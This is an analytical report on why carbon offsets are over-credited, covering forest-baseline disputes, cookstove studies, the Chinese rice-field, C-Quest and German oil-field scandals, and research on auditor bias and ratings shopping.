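Two of Mitchard and colleagues' objections concern arithmetic. West and colleagues compared their estimate with the 89 million credits that developers expected, but the projects had received about 65 million. They also included in the baselines forest that was lost before the projects began, which made each hectare saved appear to hold too little carbon. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Mitchard and colleagues acknowledge that this is still far from 100%, so their case depends mainly on their objections to the satellite data and the choice of control areas.

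The global satellite dataset misses some clearing and reports some that never happened. If these errors are equally common inside and outside a project, then:

measured saving = true saving × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In wet tropical forest, the dataset's makers put the detection rate at 83% and the false alarm rate at 0.2%, so a true saving of 200 hectares would show up as about 166. In the drier parts of Africa, a field study found a detection rate of 19% and a false alarm rate of 8%, so the same saving would show up as only 22 hectares, and a successful project could easily look like a failure.

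This is a good reason to distrust the finding that African projects achieved nothing. It does little to show that the credits as a whole were valid, because the African projects in the calculation had received under 4% of them.

Some of the control areas were also poor matches. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo aimed to stop a logging concession in dense rainforest from becoming active. Three of the four areas in its synthetic control were in savanna woodland, and none was in a logging concession. West and colleagues left this project out of the credit calculation, but the problem may be wider. Mitchard and colleagues found that, for more than 80% of the projects, the surrounding area had been losing forest faster than the area around the controls. If so, the controls were probably at lower risk of deforestation than the project forests, and West and colleagues' study understated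 the savings. Their study also left out distance to roads, a leading predictor of deforestation.

West and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing running projects with sites that became projects later. Because developers had chosen both sets of sites, hidden differences between them should matter less. The projects' estimated effect ranged from 92 hectares less clearing a year to 103 hectares more, depending on the settings, and no estimate was statistically significant. Developers' baselines averaged at least 2,550 hectares of clearing a year in the three regions for which the researchers calculated them.

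Mitchard and colleagues also think the study's test of the controls was too lenient. A control passed if its forest loss differed from the project area's by no more than 0.5% of that area. Some project areas had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in all the years before the project, so their controls could be off by more than 100% and still pass. They propose two stricter tests, which 24 of the 30 sites fail. The complaint is fair, although they chose one of the cut-offs partly by eye.

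However, the credits look no better at the six sites that pass. Five of them were in the credit calculation, and they had received 59% of all the credits issued. By the critics' own corrected figures, only 6.2% of those credits represented real savings. The calculation still relies on the same satellite data and omits the same variables, but bad matches alone can't explain the low total.

The last major objection is that small changes to the method produce very different results. When Mitchard and colleagues stopped filtering the control areas by nearby deforestation, seven of 30 results reversed. One of these, in Tanzania, went from 0.19 hectares more clearing than the control to 0.01 hectares less. The median change across the estimates was about 70%, and the average was more than 200%, mostly because of two sites. West and colleagues had used the filter because many developers drew their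 boundaries tightly around standing forest. Without it, they would have compared these forests with places under much less pressure. Still, a median change of 70% is a lot of uncertainty for any one project.

### Two projects, several estimates

The two teams' figures can be compared for individual projects. The table uses Verra's project numbers, and the rounded figures are conversions from the critics' estimates in hectares:

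| | Peru 958 | Colombia 1566 |
|---|---|---|
| Credits issued | 566,843 | 22,274,745 |
| West and colleagues' estimate | 479,676 | 0 |
| Mitchard and colleagues, with the filter | 919,720 | about 2.3 million |
| Mitchard and colleagues, without the filter | about 485,000 | 0 |

Estimates of the credits Peru 958 deserved range from 15% fewer than it received to 62% more, so we can't tell from them whether it was over-credited, even though its synthetic control is one of the few that pass both of the stricter tests. The true uncertainty is probably wider, since both teams used the same satellite data and pool of control areas.

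Colombia 1566 also passes both tests, but estimates differ on whether it saved any forest. West and colleagues found no statistically significant saving and counted it as zero, which may be too harsh. Even so, the highest estimate covers only about a tenth of the credits issued. Allowing for clearing that satellites miss in wet tropical forest would raise that estimate to about 2.8 million credits, or 13% of those issued.

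The estimates for both projects are very uncertain, but for the Colombian project they are good enough to reject the claim. An auditor can tell that a proposed baseline is far too high without knowing the right one.

### Why hindsight is easier than auditing

Researchers can estimate the average share of real credits across many projects more accurately than the share for any one project. Suppose the estimate for a single project is typically off by 40 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average for 64 projects is typically off by only five points, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of projects. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that affect every project, such as clearing that satellites miss. These errors may partly explain why estimates for forest protection range from West and colleagues' 6% to Probst and colleagues' 25%. Researchers can therefore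 be fairly sure that most of the credits were worthless without being sure which ones, but a registry has to decide on credits for each project separately.

The researchers also know what happened to the control areas after the project began. Andreas Kontoleon, the West study's senior author, said in a statement quoted by TRT World that forest credits amount to "predicting whether someone will chop down a tree and selling that prediction". In the Brazilian Amazon, new government policies helped cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012. Some projects there based their forecasts on the years of heavy clearing before 2004, so they could earn credits for a decline that the government had brought about. An honest auditor might have approved those forecasts at the time.

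This excuse is weaker for the six countries that West and colleagues studied, because none of them had a nationwide fall on that scale. If bad luck were the explanation, some baselines should also have been much too low, but few projects show any sign of that. The researchers think developers may have relied on alarming trends that no longer held, kept their baselines for too long, or deliberately inflated them. Their results don't show how much each of these contributed, so the studies are much better evidence that the credits were wrong than that the auditors were negligent.

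### A randomized trial in Uganda

Matching cannot rule out hidden differences between a project and its controls. Choosing at random who gets the project is the most reliable way to avoid them. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) randomly chose 60 of 121 villages in western Uganda and offered forest owners in those 60 a yearly payment of 70,000 shillings (about USD 28) for each hectare they conserved.

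Over the two-year trial, tree cover measured from high-resolution satellite images fell by 4.2% in the villages with payments and by 9.1% in the others. The researchers found no evidence that participants had moved their clearing to nearby land. The payments therefore prevented more than half of the expected loss.

In a village with 1,000 hectares of trees, the payments would have reduced the loss from 91 hectares to 42, saving 49. The 91-hectare baseline comes from comparison villages that received no payments. Without those villages, a developer could have forecast a loss of 150 hectares and claimed to have saved 108, while a more cautious one could have forecast 50 and claimed only eight. An auditor would have had little basis for choosing between the two forecasts.

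The trial shows that researchers can reliably measure the effect of forest protection, but the result is an average, so it doesn't show which of the paid owners would have kept their trees anyway. A carbon scheme that pays owners in many villages could copy the design by starting in a random half of them and issuing credits for the average difference. That would mean holding back payments from the other half. The design can't work for a project that protects one large forest.

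### Taking the baseline away from the developer

Registries can use some of the same ideas without running a trial. Verra now leads the setting of baselines under VM0048, its new methodology for forest protection. Independent data providers map the risk of deforestation across a whole country or state, use losses from the past ten years to estimate the total future loss, and give each project a share. If a state is likely to lose 50,000 hectares a year and a project's forest carries 2% of the risk, the project's baseline is 1,000 hectares a year. Developers can no longer all claim the highest risk, because the shares can't add up to more than the total.

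*VM0048 after two years* (2026), by Calyx Global, which rates carbon credits, compares the old baselines of 15 Brazilian projects with the new maps. It estimates that these projects could receive about 40% fewer credits on average. Nearly half could lose at least 50%, and some could lose 90% or more. These projections are preliminary, since Verra had not issued any credits under VM0048 by April 2026.

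A 40% cut may not be enough. If only a quarter of the old credits were real, as Probst and colleagues estimate for forest protection, removing 40 of every 100 would leave 60, of which at most 25 would be real. The Brazilian projects may have been better or worse than that average.

Developers can also delay the change. A project that requests verification within six months of its map's release may use the old baseline once more, so developers who stand to lose the most credits have the most reason to apply early. Calyx Global expected only three of the nine projects then seeking verification in Peru and three Brazilian states to use the new maps.

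VM0048 still relies on a forecast. Suppose new policing halves deforestation across the state, and clearing in the project's forest falls from 1,000 hectares to 500 even though the developer has done nothing. The project can claim a saving of 500 hectares until Verra next updates the baseline. Under VM0048, Verra does this every six years rather than every ten.

Verra avoids this problem in VM0045, a methodology for managed forests, by updating the baseline with data from plots in a national forest inventory. If logging slows everywhere, the baseline changes too. Verra issued 18,326 credits to a project in the Appalachians, the first under this methodology to carry ICVCM's quality label (Verra, 2025). Developers using this methodology can't know in advance how many credits they will earn, which makes their projects harder to finance.

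Matched plots don't solve adverse selection. Massachusetts Audubon kept its land as wildlife habitat, so that land would still compare well with similar forests whose owners log them. Unless the matching accounts for owners' plans, those who don't intend to log can keep earning credits for doing nothing. West and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately damage the comparison areas to make a project look better, and that some forests may have no good comparison areas. An auditor would have to check for both problems.

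The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism requires baselines to be below business as usual. The rules that governments adopted in 2021 allow methodologies to base them on the best available technology, the best-performing comparable activities, or past emissions adjusted downwards. This protects buyers against modest errors, but how well depends on the estimate of business as usual. If a similar rule cut the illustrative forest's baseline from 1,000 hectares to 900, the project would still earn 160,000 credits, four times what the synthetic control supports. An auditor would also still have to judge whether the project needed the revenue.

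VM0048 leaves the auditor with less guesswork. Developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and report their own forest losses, but an auditor can check these against field samples and other satellite images. It is harder to judge whether the risk map suits the forest. Calyx Global points out that these maps often leave out how people use the land, so a well-protected state reserve at the edge of a farming frontier can be assigned the same risk as the unguarded forest next to it. An auditor could find out that the reserve has had guards for decades, but this would help only if the rules let auditors challenge a baseline that Verra had supplied.

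## How much of the error lay in facts an auditor could check

If unknowable baselines were the only cause of over-crediting, auditors should still catch other errors, such as when half the stoves are missing or a rice field is smaller than the developer says. Errors fall into three kinds, depending on what it would take to catch them. Some concern observable facts, which a visit, a meter or a satellite image could settle, such as whether a household uses its new stove. Others concern checkable parameters, which are numbers that an auditor can't see on site but can compare with published research. The rest concern the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the project.

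### Cookstoves

A cookstove project hands out stoves that burn less wood or charcoal than an open fire and claims credits for the fuel saved. Roughly, the calculation is:

credits = stoves handed out × share in use × share of meals cooked on them × fuel saved per stove × share of wood that does not regrow × emissions per tonne of fuel

Only wood that doesn't regrow counts towards the CO2 saving, because new trees take the CO2 back out of the air.

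*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) redid this calculation for 51 projects in 25 countries, which account for 40% of the credits issued under the five methodologies it studied. It included a project only if the project's credits could be reproduced exactly from its own documents, and then replaced the developer's inputs with values from published research. The sample had received 26.7 million credits for an estimated saving of 2.9 million tonnes, so it was over-credited 9.2 times (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5). By that estimate, about 11% of the credits were real. Probst and colleagues give the same share for cookstoves, so the two figures are probably not independent.

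The researchers also corrected one input at a time:

| Input | Times over-credited when only this input is corrected | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wood that does not regrow | 1.7 | Published regional estimates |
| Wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal | 1.5 | Published estimates or local measurement |
| Share of stoves in use | 1.4 | A visit or a meter |
| Share of meals cooked on the new stove | 1.4 | A meter |
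| Fuel used before and after | 1.4 | Weighing the fuel, or sales records |
| Continued use of the old stove | 1.1 | A sensor on the old stove |
| Extra cooking because the new stove is cheaper to run | 1.0 | Weighing the fuel |
| Emissions per tonne of fuel | 0.6 | Published measurements |

The last figure is below one because developers' values for emissions per tonne were, on balance, too low and cost them credits.

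The errors about what households did multiply to a factor of about 3, and the errors in published numbers multiply to about 1.5. Together they give 4.6 rather than the full 9.2, probably because the errors interact and different projects went wrong in different ways. This division is therefore rough, but it suggests that observable facts account for a large part of the error.

The developers' surveys found that 86% of the stoves were in use and that households cooked 98% of meals on them. Independent studies of similar projects typically find 58% and 52%. The surveys found that households still used the old stove for 2% of meals, compared with 68% in the independent studies.

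More surveys of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In one methodology's standard survey, households report whether they used the new stove in the last week or month. A yes counts as full use for the next year or two, with a deduction if the household also reports using the old stove. Answers given to please the developer can double the reported use. The independent studies relied on repeated surveys, photographs, sensors and interviewers with no tie to the developer. A survey of that quality could show whether a stove is in use at all, but only a meter can show how many meals a family cooks on it. Project staff can also weigh a household's fuel over several days, but families use the new stove more while someone is watching. To allow for this, Gill-Wiehl and colleagues assume that true use could be up to 53% lower than staff record.

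Gold Standard's metered methodology over-credited projects by a factor of only 1.5, and the confidence interval (0.6 to 2.4) includes accurate crediting. This is limited evidence for meters because it comes from three wood-pellet stove projects. None had earned any credits yet, so the researchers had to use the developers' forecasts. They also left the metered figures uncorrected, which assumes that the meters work. The result therefore shows how little error remains if stove use is known accurately.

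Researchers estimate the share of wood that doesn't regrow by modelling how much wood people collect in a region and how fast the trees grow back, since neither a survey nor a meter can measure it. Developers' values averaged three times the published estimates, and one was 16 times as high. Better figures had been in print for eight years, yet every project used a higher one. An auditor could easily have found the discrepancy, but the methodologies let developers use default values or calculate their own with a UN tool. The same thing happened with charcoal, where the default was six tonnes of wood per tonne of charcoal. A UN panel cut this to four in 2022, and every project that converted charcoal to wood had used at least 4.8.

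Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found that some developers tracked customers' fuel purchases but left those records out of the calculation. An auditor could have asked for these records and compared them with the survey answers.

The researchers made little or no correction for additionality, so their estimate leaves out most or all of the error in the counterfactual. If a fifth of the households would have bought a similar stove anyway, the over-crediting would be 11.5 times, not 9.2. The figures therefore can't show that the counterfactual matters less than the other errors, but they do show that those errors can produce ninefold over-crediting without it.

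Stove practitioners have objected more to the proposed remedy than to the need for scrutiny. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want the market to fund only the cleanest stoves, such as those that run on gas, electricity or ethanol. In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, Roth, Masera and colleagues welcome the scrutiny but oppose a remedy that leaves out the poorest households.

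### Chinese rice fields

Flooded rice fields give off methane, and farmers can reduce it by draining the fields for part of the season. In 2024 Verra rejected 37 Chinese projects that claimed credits for this. It had already issued 4.56 million credits to 25 of them, or 0.43% of all its credits.

Most of the four reasons Verra gave concern facts that someone could have checked. Developers had overstated the area of their fields, which satellite images or land records could have shown. They had classed projects as small-scale, which brings simpler rules, and an auditor can check that status against a size limit. They also lacked evidence of how farmers had managed water before the project and whether that had changed. An auditor could at least have asked for this evidence and refused approval without it. Only the last reason, that developers had not properly demonstrated additionality, concerns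 the counterfactual. Verra hasn't said how many credits each fault accounted for.

Verra sent formal notices to the four auditing firms involved and gave them 15 days to produce a plan for preventing the same problems. In March 2025 it judged their explanations inadequate and suspended them from auditing farming and forestry projects. The suspension applied worldwide to three Chinese firms but only to projects in China for the German firm TÜV Nord, according to Verra (2025). Verra told developers who had hired these firms to find another auditor, but later resumed reviewing some of the affected projects.

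The suspensions were a real penalty, but Verra imposed them only after a whistleblower had raised concerns, as Carbon Pulse reported in *Verra suspends four VVBs involved in rice carbon over-crediting scandal* (2025). Verra's own staff had registered all 37 projects, yet Verra presents the suspensions as proof that its oversight works. The review that led to the rejections used satellite data, and staff could have asked for such data before issuing any credits.

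In another Chinese case, Verra rejected four land-use projects run by a fertiliser company after their auditors could not confirm that the authorities had approved the projects or that the company's documents were genuine. Verra also began reviewing 45 other projects.

### C-Quest's stoves

C-Quest Capital ran cookstove projects in Africa and Southeast Asia. In October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused its former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, of using false data to obtain millions of credits (*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*).

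According to the prosecutors, surveys in Malawi and Zambia in 2021 showed about half the savings the company had expected. Newcombe called this "a disaster for us", and the executives agreed to change the results and have an outsider fill in false survey forms. The prosecutors say the company also claimed some stoves that nobody had installed. Employees allegedly rebuilt or repaired missing or broken stoves in a survey sample, then reported them as working.

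Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors. They declined to charge the company, which had reported the misconduct before it became public. The US derivatives regulator settled with the company and Steele and sued Newcombe (Bracewell, *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud*, 2025). Newcombe's lawyers deny the allegations (India Today NE, *Assam's Nalbari-born scientist charged in U.S. carbon-credit fraud scheme*). In December 2024 a judge postponed the criminal trial because Newcombe was having cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). In August 2025 the judge in the case against him declined a government request to speed it up (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). No trial or verdict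 appears to have been reported since.

The false claims were mostly about physical objects, which an auditor could have checked by picking households at random from the full list, arriving unannounced and looking for the stove. Repairing the stoves in one sample would not have fooled an auditor who drew a different one. Verra still has a point when it blames the developer's alleged fraud rather than the auditors. An auditor who reads a stack of survey forms may have no way to spot the false ones, and the prosecutors have not accused any auditor of wrongdoing.

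An ordinary, competent check would probably have exposed the fraud over stoves that nobody installed. To detect altered answers about fuel, an auditor would have had to interview the same families again, and they might have misremembered. The prosecutors' statement doesn't describe what the auditors did, so we can't tell from it whether they skipped required checks or the rules required too few.

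Sometimes the paperwork makes such a check impossible. Drilled's reporter found an Indian cookstove project that had no user agreements of its own because the developer hadn't yet distributed the stoves. Its file contained agreements from one of the developer's earlier projects. Other projects gave users' locations only by state. Trishant Dev, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, said it seemed the developers didn't want anyone to reach the users independently. An auditor can still refuse to approve a project that doesn't supply users' addresses.

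Verra cancelled five million C-Quest credits (Keating, *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*). The prosecutors measure the fraud against what Verra's methodology would have allowed with honest data. If that methodology also overstated the share of wood that doesn't regrow, some of the remaining credits are worthless too, even if the data behind them was honest.

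### German credits for Chinese oil fields

German law requires fuel suppliers to cut the emissions from their products. It let them count cuts made at oil wells abroad, known as upstream emission reductions. A typical project captures gas that comes up with the oil and that operators would otherwise burn off in a flare. Most of the projects were in China, and German auditing firms checked them.

An auditor can easily check whether such a plant exists. Yet Clean Energy Wire's *Germany suspects serious environmental crime in Chinese CO2 reduction projects* reported that the German Environment Agency was examining 40 of the 69 Chinese projects it had approved. The public broadcaster ZDF claimed that more than a quarter were fake. According to a paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the agency had approved the Chinese projects without checking them itself because it trusted the auditors.

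The German Environment Agency quickly found problems once it started checking claims. Its *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects* (2024) describes eight projects that had applied for credits for 2023, covering about 215,000 tonnes. Seven withdrew after the agency confronted them with inconsistencies and threatened to inspect the sites. The agency refused the eighth because satellite images and technical analysis showed that work had begun too early. The agency asked to visit 21 projects in all, and only five agreed without restrictions.

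The agency treats a refusal as a strong sign that the developer is unwilling to meet its obligations or lacks the control over the project that the rules require. A refusal doesn't prove that the project is fake, since a developer may not control access to a Chinese oil field. Table.Media's *Fraud cases* (2024) reports that by September 2024 the agency planned to reverse 45 projects and saw systematic fraud.

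Verra's defence of auditors in the C-Quest case doesn't apply to the German case. Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 managers and employees of the auditing firms for fraud because they suspected them of deceiving the agency about whether projects existed or qualified. These were only suspicions, but if they are correct, the auditors knew the facts and misreported them.

### Why scandals can't give the share

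The rice projects had received 4.56 million credits, and Verra cancelled five million from C-Quest. Media reports cited in another Bundestag paper put the suspect German projects at more than 7.6 million tonnes. The three cases add up to about 17 million, while Probst and colleagues estimate that 812 million credits in their sample represent no real reduction.

Lax checking may explain more than 2% of the problem, because that figure covers only the cases that came to light. Nobody has gone back to most projects to count the stoves or measure the fields.

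Most offset scandals involve facts an auditor could check, but this doesn't show that most over-crediting does, because checkable errors are easier to expose. A reporter can photograph a kitchen with no stove in it, and a prosecutor can subpoena an email about altering a survey, but a wind farm that investors would have built anyway looks the same as one that needed the credits. In forest protection, where a developer's forecast of clearing can be several times too high, the baseline may account for most of the excess credits.

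Repeat audits of randomly chosen projects would give a better answer, if the auditors visited the sites and recorded which error produced each excess credit. The cookstove study comes closer to this than the scandals do, because Gill-Wiehl and colleagues chose projects mainly for their size and variety rather than because they were already notorious. But it covers only one type of project.

### The first Paris Agreement credits

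In February 2026 a UN body approved the first credits under the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, the CDM's successor, for a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. According to UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026), the stoves reduce harmful smoke in homes and ease pressure on forests. S&P Global's *UN greenlights first credits under Article 6.4 from Myanmar cookstove project* (2026) reports that more than 165 other projects are due to move over from the CDM, so the UN's handling of this one matters well beyond Myanmar.

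According to a critical report by three campaign and policy groups, summarised in Down To Earth (2026), auditors could not visit the sites because of the civil war and interviewed people remotely instead. Part of the project is in Sagaing, which had thousands of conflict-related incidents during the crediting period and has more than a third of Myanmar's internally displaced people. Families who have fled may have left their stoves behind, and those an interviewer can still reach may not be typical. In peacetime an auditor could have settled the matter by visiting. The German agency had already concluded in 2024 that paper reviews and satellite images are often not enough to uncover abuse, and remote interviews also depend on what people choose to say.

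The critics' estimates depend on which rules they apply. Down To Earth also reports an analysis by two campaign groups, Plan 1.5 and Carbon Market Watch, and academics from the University of California, Berkeley. They estimated that under the old CDM rules, the project may have received more than 14 times the credits it deserved. The UN body then applied revised rules that cut the credits by 40%. That alone would reduce a factor of 14 to about 8, and Carbon Market Watch later put it at 7 under the revised rules. Three Berkeley researchers also wrote the cookstove study, so the estimates may share some of its assumptions about how people use stoves.

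Global Forest Coalition's *Carbon Credits Under Fire* (2026) also gives a much worse figure, with only one in 26 of the first credits likely to be real. The figure apparently comes from an April 2025 analysis of the first programme in line to leave the CDM. Carbon Market Watch's *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* (2026) says the UN body tried to limit the over-crediting after that analysis appeared, so the figure shouldn't be used for credits issued under the revised rules.

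Down To Earth quotes no reply to the critics from the UN body or the developer. In an earlier statement to Drilled, the UN body said it accredits auditors only after a rigorous assessment and regularly monitors their performance. It was answering a question about conflicts of interest, not about whether remote interviews can replace site visits.

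## How weak evidence and auditor incentives act together

It often takes both a lenient auditor and a baseline that nobody can verify to produce a worthless credit. Weak evidence makes a doubtful project easy to approve, and the hope of more work from the developer gives the auditor a reason to approve it. If removing either cause would have stopped the credit, each is fully to blame. The percentages of worthless credits attributed to each cause in the cookstove, rice and oil-field cases therefore don't have to add up to 100.

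### One hundred applications

Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 projects of equal size apply for credits and 20 of them are additional. The auditor has weak evidence, such as the developer's own forecasts. A disinterested auditor, who gains nothing from either answer, passes 80% of the additional projects and 30% of the others. A lenient auditor, who wants to keep clients happy, passes 95% of the additional projects and 80% of the others on the same evidence. With perfect evidence, a disinterested auditor makes no mistakes, while a lenient one knows which projects are not additional and still passes half of them.

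| Evidence | Auditor | Additional projects approved (of 20) | Other projects approved (of 80) | Share of approvals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Lenient | 19 | 64 | 23% |
| Weak | Disinterested | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Perfect | Lenient | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Perfect | Disinterested | 20 | 0 | 100% |

A registry that starts with lenient auditors and weak evidence gains 17 percentage points by making the auditors disinterested. If it had perfected the evidence first, it would gain 67 points from the same change. A registry that tried only one reform would see a modest improvement and might mistakenly conclude that it had chosen the wrong one.

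Disinterested auditors alone would remove 40 of the 64 unsound approvals, and perfect evidence alone would remove 24. These add up to 64 only because of the assumption that a lenient auditor would still pass half the bad projects when the evidence against them was plain. If the auditor passed only 10% of them, perfect evidence alone would remove 56 unsound approvals, while disinterested auditors alone would still remove 40. Weak evidence would then account for 87.5% of the problem and auditor incentives for 62.5%, or 150% in total. Plain evidence should restrain some auditors, but it doesn't restrain all of them, since client-paid auditors in Gujarat reported illegal chimney readings as legal.

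The quality of the approved projects depends on who applies and on how well the audit separates good projects from bad:

sound approvals ÷ unsound approvals = (additional applicants ÷ other applicants) × (pass rate of additional projects ÷ pass rate of the others)

The ratio of additional projects to others among the applicants here is 20 to 80, or 0.25. Additional projects pass about 2.7 times as often as the others with the disinterested auditor who has weak evidence, and 1.2 times as often with the lenient one. For 90% of approvals to be sound, they would have to pass 36 times as often, so an auditor who passed 80% of the additional projects could pass only about 2% of the others. Few auditors, however honest, could do that using a developer's forecasts.

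Adverse selection makes the auditor's task harder by lowering the share of sound applicants. If only 10 of the 100 projects are additional, the disinterested auditor with weak evidence approves eight of them and 27 that are not additional. That makes 23% of the approvals sound, which is no better than the lenient auditor's result when 20 projects were additional.

If the evidence is worthless, the auditor can't tell additional projects from non-additional ones and passes both at the same rate. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are additional. An auditor who passes 90% of all projects approves 18 additional and 72 non-additional projects, while one who passes 10% approves two and eight. Either way, 20% of the approved projects are additional, the same share as among the applicants. Independence then changes the number of credits but not their quality. The stricter auditor keeps 64 more non-additional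 projects off the market but also turns away 16 more additional ones.

Strictness does improve the quality of approvals when the evidence is weak but still informative. With the same files, a disinterested auditor might demand stronger proof and pass only 40% of the additional projects and 5% of the others. Eight of the 12 approved projects, or 67%, would then be additional, but 12 other additional projects would be rejected. An auditor who depends on repeat business could hardly afford to be this strict, so poor incentives also stop auditors from making the best use of the evidence they have.

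### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

A lenient auditor may sincerely believe that every approval was right. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the effect on 139 auditors from one Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor read five short cases for which US accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as how to record the purchase of a loss-making football team. The researchers told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared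 with 21% in the second. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

The gap is small, but the researchers did very little to produce it. The auditors met no client, earned nothing from their answers and didn't have to justify them. They also had reason to guard against bias, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

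In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information about a fictional company. The advisers publicly advised their own side on the price, then privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. A panel of professors had valued it at USD 14 million, and advisers earned an extra USD 3 if their private estimate was within USD 3 million of that figure.

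Even in private, sellers' advisers valued the company at USD 17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at USD 9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had affected them, but on average they thought it had moved their estimates by less than USD 1 million.

Some advisers received a flat fee, some were paid according to their client's result, and some could hope for more business from the client. The researchers found no significant difference in bias between these arrangements, but with only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, they could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the advisers on a flat fee were also biased, although they gained nothing by it.

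In a third experiment, all the advisers received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well each adviser knew the client. Those who never met the client still leaned towards the client's side, by USD 1.4 million on average. The others leaned by USD 3.5 million, though the difference could be due to chance.

These results suggest that paying carbon auditors a flat fee from a central fund might not remove the bias if they still thought of the developer as their client. However, unlike carbon auditors, the advisers had to take a side before giving a neutral opinion. The effect was smaller in the experiment with professional auditors, whose work is closer to carbon auditing.

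Studies of court experts have found a similar pattern. In real trials, opposing experts tend to score the same offender in favour of whichever side hired them, but lawyers may be choosing experts who already agree with them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files and deceived them into believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations on some measures. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

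Being hired can change an expert's judgment even when the client had no chance to pick a sympathetic one. A carbon developer may therefore benefit both from choosing a lenient auditor and from that auditor becoming more lenient once hired.

### Do carbon audits invite this bias?

Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, say that carbon audits meet all three conditions under which self-serving bias is strongest: the question is ambiguous, the auditor reviews somebody else's proposal instead of making a fresh decision, and a strict finding has immediate drawbacks while the risks of a lenient one are distant and uncertain.

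Carbon audits involve ambiguity, and an auditor needs some room for interpretation to favour a client without noticing. The experiment with accountants can't show how much ambiguity mattered, because all five cases were ambiguous. Research on court experts gives some support to the idea that weak evidence increases bias. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises work suggesting that experts may be more inclined to side with whoever hired them when the evidence is flawed.

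The evidence that reviewing someone else's figure strengthens the bias is weaker. Moore and colleagues asked half their auditors to work out the right accounting figure themselves before they saw the company's. This should have reduced the bias if reviewing strengthens it, but it made no significant difference. Requiring carbon auditors to write down their own baseline before opening the developer's file might therefore achieve less than expected, though a single small experiment can't settle the matter.

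The imbalance between immediate and distant consequences applies well to carbon audits. Bazerman and colleagues add in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* that people worry less about harming a statistical victim than about harming someone they know. A carbon auditor may have spent a week with the developer's staff, who could lose their jobs if the project fails, while the people harmed by a few thousand extra tonnes of CO2 are strangers all over the world.

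Even a slight bias can compound, because the calculation often multiplies several judgments together. The cookstove formula has five factors besides the number of stoves. Each figure could look reasonable on its own, but an auditor who accepts all five at 10% above their best estimates will approve about 61% too many credits, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61.

Ambiguous evidence doesn't explain every audit failure. Giles and Coglianese describe a forest project where the auditor accepted a fire risk rating of zero despite seeing unattended fires throughout the site. Rating fire risk takes some judgment, but it is hard to see how an honest assessment could produce a zero.

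To the extent that the bias is unconscious, penalties will deter auditors less than theory predicts. The earlier calculation of when a suspension would deter an auditor assumed that the auditor knew the claim was inflated and weighed the risk of being caught. An auditor who sincerely thinks the baseline is fair sees no risk to weigh. Penalties can still help, because a firm's managers can respond to them by adding reviewers or requiring more evidence.

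### Shopping among honest auditors

Ambiguity can also inflate approvals when every auditor is honest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high grades to many securities that later failed. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Skreta and Veldkamp explain how this could have happened even if no agency was biased.

In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the asset's seller decides which forecasts investors see. Suppose a simple bond deserves a score of 70 and three agencies give it 69, 70 and 71. The seller has little to gain by hiding any of these, because investors pay more when several ratings agree. A complex bundle of mortgages might also deserve 70 but get 55, 70 and 85. If the seller publishes only the 85, investors see an inflated rating, although the three agencies were right on average.

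Sellers therefore shop for ratings once assets become complex enough. They may even make an asset more complex to get a wider choice of ratings.

The illustrative 100 projects show what shopping could do to carbon credits. Suppose every auditor is disinterested and has the same weak evidence, but a developer whose project fails can try another firm. If the auditors' mistakes are independent of each other, the results are:

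| Auditors each developer may try | Additional projects approved (of 20) | Other projects approved (of 80) | Share of approvals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| 2 | 19 | 41 | 32% |
| 3 | 20 | 53 | 27% |
| 5 | 20 | 67 | 23% |

When a developer can try five auditors, a market of honest auditors does no better than the single lenient one. If the evidence were perfect, every honest auditor would reject the same 80 projects, and trying more auditors would not help the developer.

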